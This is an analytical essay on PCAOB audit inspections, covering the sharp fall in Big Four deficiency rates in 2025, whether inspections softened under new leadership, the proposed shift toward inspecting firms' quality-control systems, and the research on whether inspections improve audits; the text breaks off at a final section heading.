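The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, because it may inspect a different mix of audits. But the mix hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. At each of the four firms, inspectors chose 48 audits based on risk and 12 at random in both years. The target team chose the other four, except at Deloitte in 2024, where it chose three.

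The table totals the figures in the inspection reports on PwC, KPMG, EY (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026)) and Deloitte (PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026)).

| Deficient audits, Big Four | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen for risk** | 47 of 171 (27%) | 45 of 192 (23%) | 19 of 192 (10%) |
| **Chosen at random or by the target team** | 12 of 59 (20%) | 5 of 63 (8%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

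The rate among the other audits also fell, from 8% to 2%, though these numbers are small. If inspectors had simply chosen less risky audits in 2025, that rate should have stayed about the same.

Inspectors also kept reviewing difficult subjects such as revenue. In 2024 they reviewed revenue in 179 Big Four audits and found deficiencies in that area in 20. In 2025 they reviewed it in 185 and found deficiencies in 8. The reports don't show how risky the 48 "risk-based" audits were or how deeply inspectors probed each one, so an easier selection could still explain some of the fall, though probably not most of it.

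### The case for better audits

EY credits its own efforts, saying it invested $1 billion in technology and staff, does more of the work earlier in the year, and has standardised its methods. It also lost a net 101 public-company clients between January 2023 and June 2025, partly because it was trying to improve quality, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Elam (2025) in *EY's AuditClean Up*.

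Dropping difficult clients can reduce a firm's deficiency rate without improving any audits, but it couldn't easily have had such a large effect. Judging from its inspection report, EY performs very roughly 1,550 issuer audits. If it previously performed 101 more, 28% of the total were deficient, and every client it lost had a deficient audit, the rate would fall only to about 23%. The effect on the inspected audits could be larger, because inspectors look for the same risky companies that EY may have wanted to drop.

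The timing supports EY's account. On September 25, 2025, George Botic, the PCAOB's acting chair, announced that preliminary deficiency rates at the six largest firms were down. He told Ho it was too early to know by how much. On October 1, EY forecast a rate below 10%, according to Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). The PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, didn't take office until February 2026. Going Concern concludes that people who suspect the new board of manipulating the numbers will have to wait for next year's reports to check.

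That goes slightly too far, because the new board approved the final reports and could change any finding in them. But EY had forecast a rate below 10%, or at most six deficient audits out of 64, and the final report has three. This suggests that the board removed three at most. Even with those three included, EY's rate would have been 9%, still a third of what it was the year before. The true rate could have been higher if EY had already assumed in October that it would win some disputes.

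The board would have had to clear about 30 deficient audits to turn the Big Four's combined deficiency rate from 20% into 8%. Dozens of inspectors and partners would have known, and at least one of them would very likely have told a reporter or a member of Congress.

The fall also began earlier, in the 2024 inspections, when the Big Four's rate dropped from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB's chair at the time, Erica Williams, had publicly attacked the firms over audit quality. The PCAOB announced the result in March 2025 and published a staff study of it the same day.

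### A regulator under threat

The argument that inspections became softer doesn't depend on the new board. The PCAOB was in serious trouble throughout 2025, while its inspectors were reviewing the audit files.

Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for a new administration, had recommended abolishing the board. The House passed a budget bill that would have done so, but the Senate removed the provision. In July 2025 Williams left, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Canadian Accountant. The SEC later replaced every member except Botic.

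The Center for Audit Quality (2026) reported that in January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, a cut of 9.4%. The staff shrank by about 5%, and the SEC cut board members' pay roughly in half. Lower pay might make it harder to find good candidates for the board.

Regulatory capture usually means a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. People worried about the PCAOB have reason to suspect capture, since Logothetis is a retired EY auditor. Kramer points out that Logothetis's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, who decides firms' appeals against findings, also came from EY. EY then had the largest improvement.

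Kramer wants the PCAOB and the SEC to confirm that these people stayed out of decisions about EY. Both should, because it would take almost no effort. However, the board that approved the reports included PCAOB insiders as well as outsiders from the firms. Of its four members at the time, Botic had run the PCAOB's inspections and Steven Laughton had been on its senior staff.

Government can also put pressure on a regulator for its own reasons. The SEC controls the PCAOB's budget and can dismiss its members at will, so an administration that wants less regulation can get it without the audit firms' help. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* observes that changing the board after an election is not new. An elected government may reasonably want cheaper or less frequent inspections, but it shouldn't influence the judgment of whether a particular audit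 had enough evidence.

We don't know how the threat affected individual inspectors. Those who feared for their jobs might have avoided fights with the largest firms. But an agency that Congress may abolish has reason to find serious problems, which would show that the public still needs it. Its leaders could also benefit from announcing that audits had improved under their supervision.

Kramer's other main clue is the dates on the reports. In 2025 all the Big Four reports were dated February 26. In 2026 the reports on KPMG and Deloitte were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer suspects that the last two were delayed while PwC and EY persuaded the board to drop findings. He thinks an appeal to the SEC is less likely, because the PCAOB would normally have published a redacted report while the appeal was pending.

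This is weak evidence. A firm might contest a finding and lose, which would also cause delay. If Logothetis had to stay out of the decision on EY, arranging that could also have taken time. Kramer admits his theory involves "piling one speculation on top of another".

### What happened at other firms

The PCAOB's staff report of October 2026 provides a better test than the dates. It covers 780 audits by 143 firms. Jha gives the rates for several groups outside the Big Four:

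| Group | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year** | 52% | 18% |
| **US firms outside the global networks, inspected at least every three years** | 53% | 32% |
| **Non-US firms in the global networks** | 24% | 26% |
| **Non-US firms outside the networks** | 76% | 58% |

The deficiency rate for unaffiliated US firms with more than 100 issuer clients fell by about two-thirds, slightly more in proportion than the Big Four's. EY's billion dollars can't have improved audits at these small competitors. Since firms with such different resources improved in the same year, a change in the inspections becomes a more plausible explanation.

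These figures also make it less likely that the PCAOB was favouring only the Big Four. If inspectors had become more lenient everywhere, the rate for non-US network firms should also have fallen, but it rose slightly. Both comparisons are limited, however, by the firms inspected. The unaffiliated group contained only eight annually inspected firms in 2024, so one or two bad firms could move its rate a lot, and the PCAOB inspects most foreign firms only every third year, so it inspected different ones in 2024 and 2025.

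Regulators in other countries didn't see a similar improvement either. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a 2025 survey, national audit regulators found problems in 35% of inspected audits by firms in the six largest global networks, up from 34%. The regulators define findings differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the PCAOB's. But if new technology had greatly improved the big networks' audits worldwide, the global rate would probably have fallen. Whatever lowered the PCAOB's rates seems to have happened mostly in the United States.

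### Minor errors and stricter inspectors

Firms and their lawyers complain instead that the earlier rates were too high. King & Spalding advises clients that they can contest a finding on the ground that inspectors interpreted a standard too aggressively. The Center for Audit Quality stresses that deficiencies rarely lead companies to correct their accounts. If inspectors became too strict around 2022 and then relaxed, the rate could rise and fall without much change in the audits.

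The deficiency rate is sensitive to this, because an audit with one serious enough gap counts the same as an audit with ten. Many of the gaps also involve judgement. In one of EY's three deficient audits from 2025, the client offered its customers sales incentives, and its managers reviewed customer-level budgets to estimate the cost. EY tested this review but did not evaluate the specific steps the managers took to decide whether the budgets were reasonable.

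Suppose the file shows that a manager questioned three budgets and then approved them all. One inspector might accept this, while another might want to know what would have made the manager reject a budget. Both positions are defensible, and a small change in what inspectors accept could clear many audits at once.

Findings about controls fell sharply. The 2024 inspection reports on the Big Four cited the standard on auditing internal control 105 times, and the 2025 reports cited it 27 times. At EY the number went from 54 to 4. This could have happened because inspectors became less strict or because EY corrected a common mistake in how its staff tested controls.

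The most serious cases offer a little evidence about why deficiency rates fell. At EY and PwC, the 2023 inspections led to three cases in which a company restated its accounts or revised its report on internal control. The 2024 inspections also led to three, and the 2025 inspections led to none. If the only change had been that inspectors stopped reporting trivial gaps, serious cases should have continued at about three a year, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. This suggests that either the audits also improved or the inspectors looked less hard.

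The evidence suggests that audits improved, since the fall in deficiency rates began under a demanding chair and EY predicted its result before the new board existed. But rates fell at unrelated US firms at the same time, so better audits probably don't explain the whole fall. It would be unwise to conclude that Big Four audits are now less than half as likely to be deficient as a year earlier.

### The fall in enforcement

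The PCAOB also completed fewer enforcement actions in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counts 37, down from 51 in 2024. Penalties in cases about audit performance fell by half, from $35.5 million to $17.6 million.

The annual totals exaggerate the change. Without a single $25 million penalty, the 2024 total would have been lower than the 2025 total. The number of actions in 2025 was also close to the average for the previous five years.

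The change after Williams left on July 22, 2025, is more striking. The PCAOB completed 28 audit cases that year before her departure and five after it. The second half of 2024 was also slow, with 10 cases compared with nine in the second half of 2025. But the five cases completed after she left brought in only about $300,000 in penalties, less than 2% of the year's total.

Acting leaders may have preferred to leave big decisions to their successors. The SEC's own accounting cases also slowed. InvestmentNews' *SEC, PCAOB audit enforcement hits multiyear lows during leadership shakeups* reports that the SEC's monetary settlements in these cases fell from $907 million to $31 million, and that almost all of the $31 million came from the previous chairman's last three weeks. A co-author of the underlying research said that activity often falls when administrations change, but that it was significantly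 lower in 2025 than in the first years of the previous two SEC chairs.

Since then, the PCAOB has restricted the naming of audit clients in settled cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026). In November 2026 it announced five specialised enforcement units (PCAOB, *All Academics Updates*, 2026). The units may lead to better cases, but it is too early to tell.

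The board decides whether to bring a case, but findings begin with the staff who read the files, so a drop in penalties doesn't show that inspectors wrote softer reports. Still, a firm that expects a small penalty or none has less reason to fear a bad inspection.

### The evidence that would settle it

The PCAOB already has much of the evidence needed to explain the fall. For each audit it inspected, it has the inspectors' comment forms, the firm's answers, the draft report and the final one. If inspectors wrote about as many comment forms in 2025 as in 2024 but far fewer became findings, someone above them probably raised the threshold for a finding. If they wrote far fewer forms, the audits may have improved, or the inspectors may have become less demanding.

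The PCAOB could separate those last two possibilities by asking experienced inspectors to grade old and new files together, with the dates hidden as far as possible. Firms must keep their files for seven years, so the ones inspectors criticised in 2022 should still exist. If the graders found similar problems in both sets, the standard must have changed. This would take time away from new inspections, but even 30 files from each period could reveal a large difference.

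Outsiders can't do any of this, because the law makes inspection records confidential and the firms hold the files. Congress might get more access. Kramer notes that the confidentiality rule has an exception for information presented in a public proceeding, and argues that a congressional hearing should count as one. No court has decided whether it does.

The PCAOB could probably publish some totals without identifying a firm or a client, as it already does with deficiency rates. The most useful total would be the number of audits it removed each year between the draft and final reports. So far, Logothetis has said only that the PCAOB is working to identify what produced the 2025 results.

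The next inspection reports may not help much to explain the fall. In *Our commitment to audit quality*, EY's leaders, D'Egidio and Link, expect to sustain the firm's result in the 2026 inspection. Even if they are right, that inspection will take place under the PCAOB's new leadership, so it won't show whether the previous inspectors would have found the same deficiency rate.

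## The plan to inspect firms' quality-control systems before single audits

The Big Four's deficiency rates come from about 64 audit files that inspectors read at each firm every year. The PCAOB's new leaders want inspectors to look first at a firm's quality-control system, and to use audit files mainly to check whether that system works. Inspectors might then review far fewer audits at a firm that seems well run.

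The plan depends on QC 1000, a new PCAOB standard for firms' quality-control systems that takes effect on December 15, 2026. It replaces standards that the AICPA wrote and the PCAOB took over in 2003, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024).

### What QC 1000 requires

Under QC 1000, a firm sets quality objectives, works out what could stop it from meeting them, and designs responses (policies or checks) to those risks. It monitors whether the responses work, fixes the ones that don't, and evaluates the whole system once a year.

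Suppose a fast-growing audit firm has 400 issuer clients. One of its objectives is to accept a new client only if its staff have the time and knowledge to do the audit. The risk is that partners, who earn more when the firm grows, will accept clients anyway. The firm responds by requiring a staffing manager to check the team's schedule before approving each new client. Every year, the firm's own reviewers look at a sample of these approvals.

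The firm reports its yearly evaluation to the PCAOB on *Form QC*. The officers who sign the form certify that they are responsible for the system as a whole and that the form's disclosures are complete and accurate in all material respects. This makes it harder for a firm's leaders to blame their subordinates for a bad system, but the system is still evaluated by those who run it.

Firms originally had to comply by December 15, 2025. In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality asked for at least another year, and the PCAOB agreed in August. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2025), the PCAOB explained that some firms had problems that might be "insurmountable" by the original date.

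In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) also simplified the standard. Firms that do no work under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system to meet it. The others can choose their own evaluation date, instead of September 30. If one response fails, a firm can consider other responses to the same risk before deciding that it has a deficiency. When a firm finds a deficient audit, it has to look for the same problem in other audits only if the deficiency could have left a conclusion wrong or unsupported. The SEC approved the changes on November 2, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

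The most disputed change removed a requirement that would have made firms with more than 100 issuer clients appoint at least one independent person to evaluate the main judgements behind the firm's assessment of itself. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep this reviewer. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, replied that the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer might avoid challenging the firm. George Botic, the board member who used to run inspections, voted for the amendments but would have considered keeping the requirement for the five firms with more than 500 issuer clients.

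Logothetis is right about the reviewer's incentives. But a firm also chooses, pays and can dismiss the employees who test its system, so the same argument is a reason to be careful about relying on their work.

Inspectors will have to wait for the first self-evaluations. The proposed amendments, which the final ones closely follow, don't require a firm to evaluate its system until it has been subject to the standard for five consecutive months, according to the audit firm RSM US. The first required evaluations would come in May 2027 at the earliest, and a firm that chose March 31 as its evaluation date could wait until March 2028.

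### How many files inspectors would read

In May 2026 the PCAOB launched an Inspections Modernization Council to advise it. The council has 12 members, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Here's Who's Serving on the PCAOB's Inspections Modernization Council*. The board invited applications from auditors, company finance executives, investors and academics, among others.

PCAOB staff presented their ideas to the council in July and August. When the PCAOB (2026) published the slides, it stressed that they were for discussion and that the board had not approved or adopted them.

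The PCAOB staff's idea is for inspectors to start by assessing how risky each firm is, based on its clients, its people and incentives, how well its quality control seems to work, and outside evidence. They might look at how often clients restate their accounts, whether consulting is growing faster than audit fees, how many staff are leaving, and whether private equity investors own part of the firm. They might also use research on companies' accounts published by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls.

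The result would determine how much inspectors do:

| | Lower-risk firm | Higher-risk firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Traditional file reviews, firms inspected every year** | 10–25 | 25–60 |
| **Traditional file reviews, other firms** | 1–5 | 1–10 |
| **Sample for testing key controls** | Smaller | Larger |
| **Reliance on the firm's own tests** | Allowed, with some re-performance | Not allowed |

Inspectors would also pick extra audits because of particular risks and open other files to test specific controls. The staff gave no numbers for these, so the total might not fall as much as the table suggests.

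The slides label the traditional reviews "random". If inspectors drew all of them at random, the results would better represent a firm's audits in general than today's mostly risk-based sample does. But 10 audits is a very small sample. If one in ten of a firm's audits were deficient, a random sample of 10 would miss all the deficient ones 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). A sample of 25 would miss them all 7% of the time, and a sample of 60 would do so 0.2% of the time.

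The staff asked the council whether investors need a minimum number of reviews at each firm, and whether it would be a problem if the numbers differed among the Big Four. Inspection reports disclose how many audits were reviewed, so readers could guess that the PCAOB considered a firm with 15 reviews fairly safe and one with 50 riskier.

### Grading a failure in the system

Suppose inspectors visit the fast-growing firm and examine 40 approvals of new clients. In 14 of them, all from the Chicago office, the staffing manager approved the client without checking anyone's schedule. For two of those 14 clients, the audit team ran out of time and gathered too little evidence.

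Under the staff's proposal, the inspectors first define the failure. The rule was sensible, so the fault is in how the firm operated it rather than in its design. They then grade the impact, which is high because the firm issued two unsupported opinions. Finally, they grade the likelihood that the failure will affect other audits. They call this likelihood moderate because the Chicago office is still accepting clients but the other offices follow the rule.

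| Could it affect other audits? | High impact | Moderate impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Severe | High | Moderate |
| **Moderately likely** | High | Moderate | Low |
| **Unlikely** | Moderate | Low | Low |

The combined grade is "high". In the staff's example, anything graded moderate or above is a quality-control deficiency, so this problem qualifies. The inspectors next look for the cause and find that the Chicago manager reports to the partner who brings in new clients. They also consider how far the problem has spread.

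The final conclusion has three levels. A deficiency that is both severe and pervasive calls for "critical improvement". One that is severe or pervasive, but not both, calls for "improvement". The lowest level covers everything else. The Chicago failure is not pervasive, so its level depends on whether it is severe, and the proposal doesn't make clear what counts as severe. If "severe" means only the top left grade in the matrix, a failure that led to two unsupported opinions would fall into the lowest level. The staff probably don't intend this, and they should say so.

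Small changes in judgement can also change the result. The firm might argue that a second partner reviews every audit, so the impact is only moderate, and that Chicago has stopped accepting clients, so the likelihood is low. If the inspectors accepted both points, the grade would fall from high to low and there would be no deficiency.

### "Audit failure" instead of Part I.A

The staff would also replace Parts I.A, I.B and I.C of the inspection report with one scale for individual audits. The top level, "audit failure / not independent", covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for an opinion and should do more work, or may not have been independent of the client.

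"Improvement required" is for audits with significant breaches where the other evidence makes a material misstatement unlikely and the firm doesn't need to do more work to support its opinion. "No / limited improvement required" is for audits with minor problems or none.

This would answer a common complaint. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter on PCAOB Strategic Priorities* (2026) asks for reports that focus on material matters, and it would help readers to know which deficiencies left an opinion without support. The report would also include some significant findings that the PCAOB doesn't publish now.

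But inspectors would also have to make the difficult judgement of whether a finding was an "audit failure" or only "improvement required". At PwC's client Issuer D, every customer payment that the auditors checked had arrived before the contract amendment it was supposed to support. PwC could argue that its other work made a material misstatement unlikely, so the finding should be "improvement required". Firms would have a strong reason to dispute "audit failure" findings, because few clients want an auditor with one in its report. The label is also misleading, since many people would take it to mean that the accounts were wrong.

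Based on the staff's comparison of the old and new reports, the new ones appear to leave out breaches of independence that firms report themselves, such as the 132 at PwC. New results would also be hard to compare with the Big Four's 8% deficiency rate for 2025. The PCAOB could solve that problem by grading the same audits under both systems for two or three years.

### Letting AI read the files first

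About 90% of the PCAOB's registration and inspection data is unstructured, mostly in Word and Excel files. In June 2026 the staff scheduled the first version of a set of AI assistants that would help inspectors with comment forms and quality-control evaluations.

A more ambitious goal is an "AI-assisted first-pass inspection", in which people follow up on what the AI finds and make the final decisions. The staff mention "normative" models, which presumably learn what a normal audit looks like and flag anything unusual.

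AI software could be very useful for comparing files. It could check every BF Borgers workpaper against the previous year's and flag those where only the date had changed, a job that would take an inspector weeks. It would be less useful for detecting an invented inventory count that looked like an honest one. If AI is used to choose which files inspectors read, they should also read a random sample of the files it didn't select, or they won't know what it misses.

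### The case for starting with the system

In a speech in June 2026, Logothetis argued that inspectors now infer too much about a firm from a few audits and test its quality-control system too little. CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections* quotes him as saying "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements."

Simple arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a firm performs 1,600 audits and a staffing failure affects 80 of them. A random sample of 64 would include about three of the 80, and inspectors might treat them as unrelated mistakes. If inspectors tested the firm's staffing approvals, they could find the common cause, and fixing it would help all 80 clients.

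Logothetis's example was Marcum, an audit firm that the SEC charged in 2023 over its audits of companies set up to raise money and then buy a private business. The SEC and the PCAOB alleged that quality control had failed across the firm, partly because it had grown faster than it could handle. But Logothetis noted that these failures showed up in individual audits as poor supervision and documentation. The case is a good argument for inspecting firms' quality-control systems while continuing to review individual audit files.

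He agrees that inspectors must review both quality-control systems and individual audits. He promised a "baseline of traditional file reviews" and suggested that inspectors might sometimes review more files than they do now. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires reviews of individual audits, so the board cannot abandon them.

The Big Four, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board and the Center for Audit Quality support the change, as Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB set to consider draft strategic plan as stakeholders push competing priorities*. The firms have already spent heavily on their systems and would benefit from fewer file reviews, so their support isn't strong evidence that the change will protect investors. The Center's council of audit committee members, who hire auditors and have less to gain from lenient inspections, also favours a more risk-based approach focused on quality control.

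### The case against

A quality-control system can look good on paper while failing in practice. KPMG's training records would have shown passing marks for auditors who had cheated, and Deloitte gave Andersen's quality controls a clean report after Enron had collapsed. In both cases, someone had to look beyond the records to find the problem.

Relying on a firm's own tests makes this problem worse. The staff's risk factors include the results of the firm's annual self-evaluation and its internal monitoring. A firm that grades itself generously could look safer, have fewer files inspected and have inspectors rely more on the same internal tests. Outside evidence such as restatements would help to correct this, as would the re-performance the staff propose. But the staff also asked the council whether independent testing is necessary. It is, because without it inspectors couldn't tell a firm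 with few problems from one that doesn't look for them.

The public might also learn less. By law, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. In the invented example, the report would disclose the two bad audits but not the staffing failure that caused them. If inspectors spend more time on systems and less on audits, more of their findings will be secret unless Congress changes the law.

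Ho reports that members of the Investor Advisory Group share Botic's concerns about inspecting fewer audits and publishing less. They want firms to show that their quality controls are effective over a reasonable period before the PCAOB considers any reduction. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued that focusing only on quality control would be misguided.

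### What the board has decided

The PCAOB's board approved its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 on November 19, 2026 (*All Updates and News Releases*, PCAOB, 2026). The *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (PCAOB, 2026), issued in July, had proposed inspections focused on quality-control systems, with reviews of individual audits to "supplement and reinforce" them. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the approved plan includes an overhaul of inspections to find problems faster. The board has not adopted the staff's severity scale or ranges for file reviews.

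The board also approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 3% less than for 2026. The SEC still has to approve it. Testing systems thoroughly and still reading 64 files at each of the Big Four would probably cost more than the present inspections, so unless technology saves a lot of time, the board may soon have to choose between testing thoroughly and reading that many files.

The investors' condition is a sensible way to make that choice. For two or three years, inspectors could keep reading as many files as they do now and compare the results with each firm's Form QC. If firms that reported effective systems also had few deficient audits, the PCAOB could safely read fewer of their files. Some firms may not file their first form until the spring of 2028, so a fair comparison would take until about 2030.

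## Whether inspections improve audits: the research

A falling deficiency rate may mean that audits have improved or that inspectors have become less strict. To find out whether inspections improve audits, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the inspectors and a group of uninspected auditors to compare with the inspected ones.

Researchers have trouble finding a comparison group in the United States because every firm that audits issuers became subject to inspection at about the same time. Companies were also adjusting to the rest of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. If accounts improved after 2003, the cause could have been inspections, the new rules on internal control, or executives' fear of being prosecuted as Enron's were.

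Inspections could improve audits through deterrence, if auditors take more care because inspectors might find their mistakes. Auditors could also learn from inspectors' criticisms. Or weak firms might stop auditing issuers, which would raise average quality even if the remaining firms' audits got no better. A regulator would want to know which of these is happening, because deterrence fades if auditors stop expecting inspections, and each weak firm's exit raises average quality only once.

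### Judging audits without the files

Most researchers can't read audit files, so they use proxies, which are public signs that probably go with good or bad audits.

| Proxy | What researchers look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Restatements** | Companies that later correct their accounts | Errors that nobody discovers don't count |
| **Abnormal accruals** | Profit from estimates that a statistical model can't explain | A fast-growing company may have unusual estimates for honest reasons |
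| **Going-concern opinions** | Auditors' warnings that a company may not survive the next year | A nervous auditor may warn too often |
| **Adverse control opinions** | Auditors' reports of serious weaknesses in internal control | Companies' controls may have got worse |
| **Response to earnings news** | How far the share price moves when profit differs from forecasts | Investors may trust bad accounts |

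Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet turned into cash. If the pump company's managers lower their estimate of how many customers will fail to pay from 3% to 1%, profit rises immediately, although no money has come in. Researchers predict how large a company's accruals should be and treat any difference from the actual figure as a possible sign of manipulation.

Restatements are better evidence that accounts were wrong, but they are rare. Suppose 5% of companies restate in a year and inspections reduce that to 4%. A study would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This is one reason researchers use noisier measures that exist for every company.

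Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, used confidential data to compare 15 academic proxies with the results of PCAOB inspections and of audit firms' internal reviews. Only three proxies were significantly related to both: restatements, audit fees, and whether a company avoided reporting a loss. The last is relevant because managers who face a small loss have a reason to turn it into a small profit. Seven other proxies were related to only one of the two sets of results, and five to neither.

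Of the 30 comparisons, 13 were significant, far more than the one or two that chance alone would produce at the 5% level. A proxy can also be useful even if it disagrees with inspectors, because they judge the evidence in the file and not whether the accounts are right. But a study that relies on a single proxy deserves some suspicion.

### How investors respond to earnings

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2019), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett studied whether investors trusted company accounts more after PCAOB oversight began. Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share and it reports $2.20. The share price may rise by 5% if investors believe the figure, but by only 3% if they suspect that managers have inflated it. The earnings response coefficient measures how much the price moves in response to a given earnings surprise. Gipper and colleagues estimated it from share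 prices over the three days around each earnings announcement.

They used the PCAOB's gradual start. It carried out limited inspections of the Big Four in 2003, began full inspections of all the large firms in 2004, and took three years to reach the small ones. For the large firms, the comparison group was foreign companies listed on US exchanges whose foreign auditors the PCAOB wasn't yet inspecting. The sample had 4,289 companies with US auditors and 579 with foreign ones.

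Relative to the foreign group, US companies' share prices began to respond almost 20% more strongly to earnings surprises. A surprise that used to move the share price by 3% would now move it by about 3.6%. The increase was weak after the limited inspections and clearer after the full ones.

The foreign companies also had to obey most of the Act's other provisions, so those are less likely to have caused the difference. The increase was even larger among US companies that were exempt from audits of their internal controls. It wasn't concentrated among Arthur Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to reassure investors after Enron.

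A second test, limited to US companies with small auditors, compared those whose auditors had already been inspected with those whose auditors had not yet been. Investors' responses also rose in this test. The sample was much smaller, at 1,338 annual observations, but the test isolates the effect of inspections better because the first inspections rarely coincided with other parts of the Act.

This is good evidence that the new system made investors trust accounts more, but weaker evidence that audits improved, because investors never see the audit work either. The method also can't separate the effect of inspections from that of the PCAOB's standards and penalties, or distinguish between the effects of learning and deterrence. The departure of weak firms can't explain the result for clients of the Big Four, since all four firms stayed. Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz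 an adviser to it, although the PCAOB did not fund the study.

Investors also react to individual inspection reports, but only if they can work out which company a report is about. This is often possible when an audit firm has just a few issuer clients. Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues found in *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* that the share prices of such companies rose after a clean report and fell after one with deficiencies. Share prices didn't react when readers couldn't link a company to a particular finding. A bad report on PwC therefore probably puts little direct pressure on any one of its clients to find a better auditor.

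### Countries that kept inspectors out

In 2005 the PCAOB began inspecting foreign firms that audit companies registered with the SEC. Some governments refused to let its inspectors in, which gave researchers a comparison group.

China, the most important of these, cited security concerns. A 2013 memorandum on cooperation in enforcement did not lead to a final deal on inspections. The 2020 law that threatened to ban trading in Chinese companies' shares gave the PCAOB more leverage. On August 26, 2022, it signed an agreement with Chinese regulators that opened the way to full inspections, according to Jones Day's *U.S. and Chinese Regulators Sign Agreement on Access to Audit Materials* (2022).

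Two teams of inspectors then spent about seven weeks in Hong Kong reading files at PwC and KPMG. Yiu's *US regulators complete inspection* reports that the result removed the threat of delisting from about 170 companies. Caixin's *U.S. Audit Watchdog Finds Deficiencies in First China Inspection* (2023) reports that the inspectors reviewed eight audits and found "unacceptable rates of deficiencies". Eight audits are too few to compare Chinese auditors with others, but the findings don't suggest that inspectors had missed little by staying away.

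Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. Both groups audited companies registered with the SEC, so the main US rules applied to both. Auditors open to inspection issued going-concern opinions and reported serious weaknesses in internal control more often. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

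Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the groups before inspections began. The later difference also appeared in countries with their own audit regulator, so the PCAOB seems to have added something to local oversight.

This design separates the effect of inspections from that of the rest of the Act better than the study of investors does. Its main weakness is that governments did not bar inspectors at random. A country that refuses inspections may also differ in how its courts treat auditors or in which companies choose to list abroad, and such differences can change over time. Extra warnings could also mean that auditors had become more nervous but no more accurate, though that would not so easily explain why their clients manipulated profits less.

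Lamoreaux measured the effect of being open to inspection, which includes both the threat of a visit and what auditors learn from one. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, come closer to separating the two. They studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the US but shared an auditor with companies that were.

PCAOB inspectors don't review the audits of these unlisted clients, so the auditors had little reason to fear criticism of that work. Yet the audits improved after the firm's first inspection, beyond any effect from the threat of inspection. Most likely, the firms learned something or changed their training and methods for everyone. This is some of the best evidence that auditors also improve audits that inspectors won't review.

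*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019) found that when their auditor got a clean inspection report, companies raised additional outside capital equal to 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $500 million in assets, that is $7 million more capital and $2.5 million more investment.

Timing helps explain this result. As Shroff points out in an early draft, an inspection should first improve the accounts, and the published report should then make outsiders trust them more. The effects were larger for companies short of money and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors, which left lenders and investors there with little other information to rely on.

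Most of this research concerns the PCAOB, and the evidence about other countries' regulators is weaker. *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards* (Vanstraelen and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 years of data to compare countries before and after they set up such boards. It finds some evidence that audits improved, but the results depend on the proxy and research design used. *Auditing the auditors*, Amsterdam Business School's summary of the study, reports some evidence that the effect depends on how the board works, including whether it discloses its findings and how it enforces the rules. A country that only sets up a board may therefore gain little.

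### The small firms that left

Some firms responded to the new system by giving up their SEC clients. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 such clients did so after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The firms that left had more often avoided the profession's peer reviews or failed to comply with PCAOB rules than the firms that stayed, and the reports on them were worse. Their former clients became more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the next auditor, which DeFond and Lennox took as a sign of better auditing.

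Fargher, Jiang and Yu tested the same claim in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, using abnormal accruals and restatements. They did not find that the departing firms were worse than the small firms that took over their clients.

Their use of restatements deserves some weight, since restatements were one of the three proxies that matched both inspections and internal reviews in Aobdia's data. A new auditor may also issue more warnings because it doesn't know the client well. The Act probably drove out firms with a poor record of following the rules, but it is less certain that their clients' accounts got better as a result.

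It is also unclear how much of this was due to inspections. The firms left between 2002 and 2004, and the PCAOB began inspecting small firms only in 2004. Most probably left before they could be inspected, perhaps to avoid inspection or the cost of registering and meeting other new rules. The departures didn't remove every weak firm, and an inspection programme can't rely on bad firms to leave on their own. BF Borgers, for example, kept growing despite its inspection results.

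### What auditors change after a bad inspection

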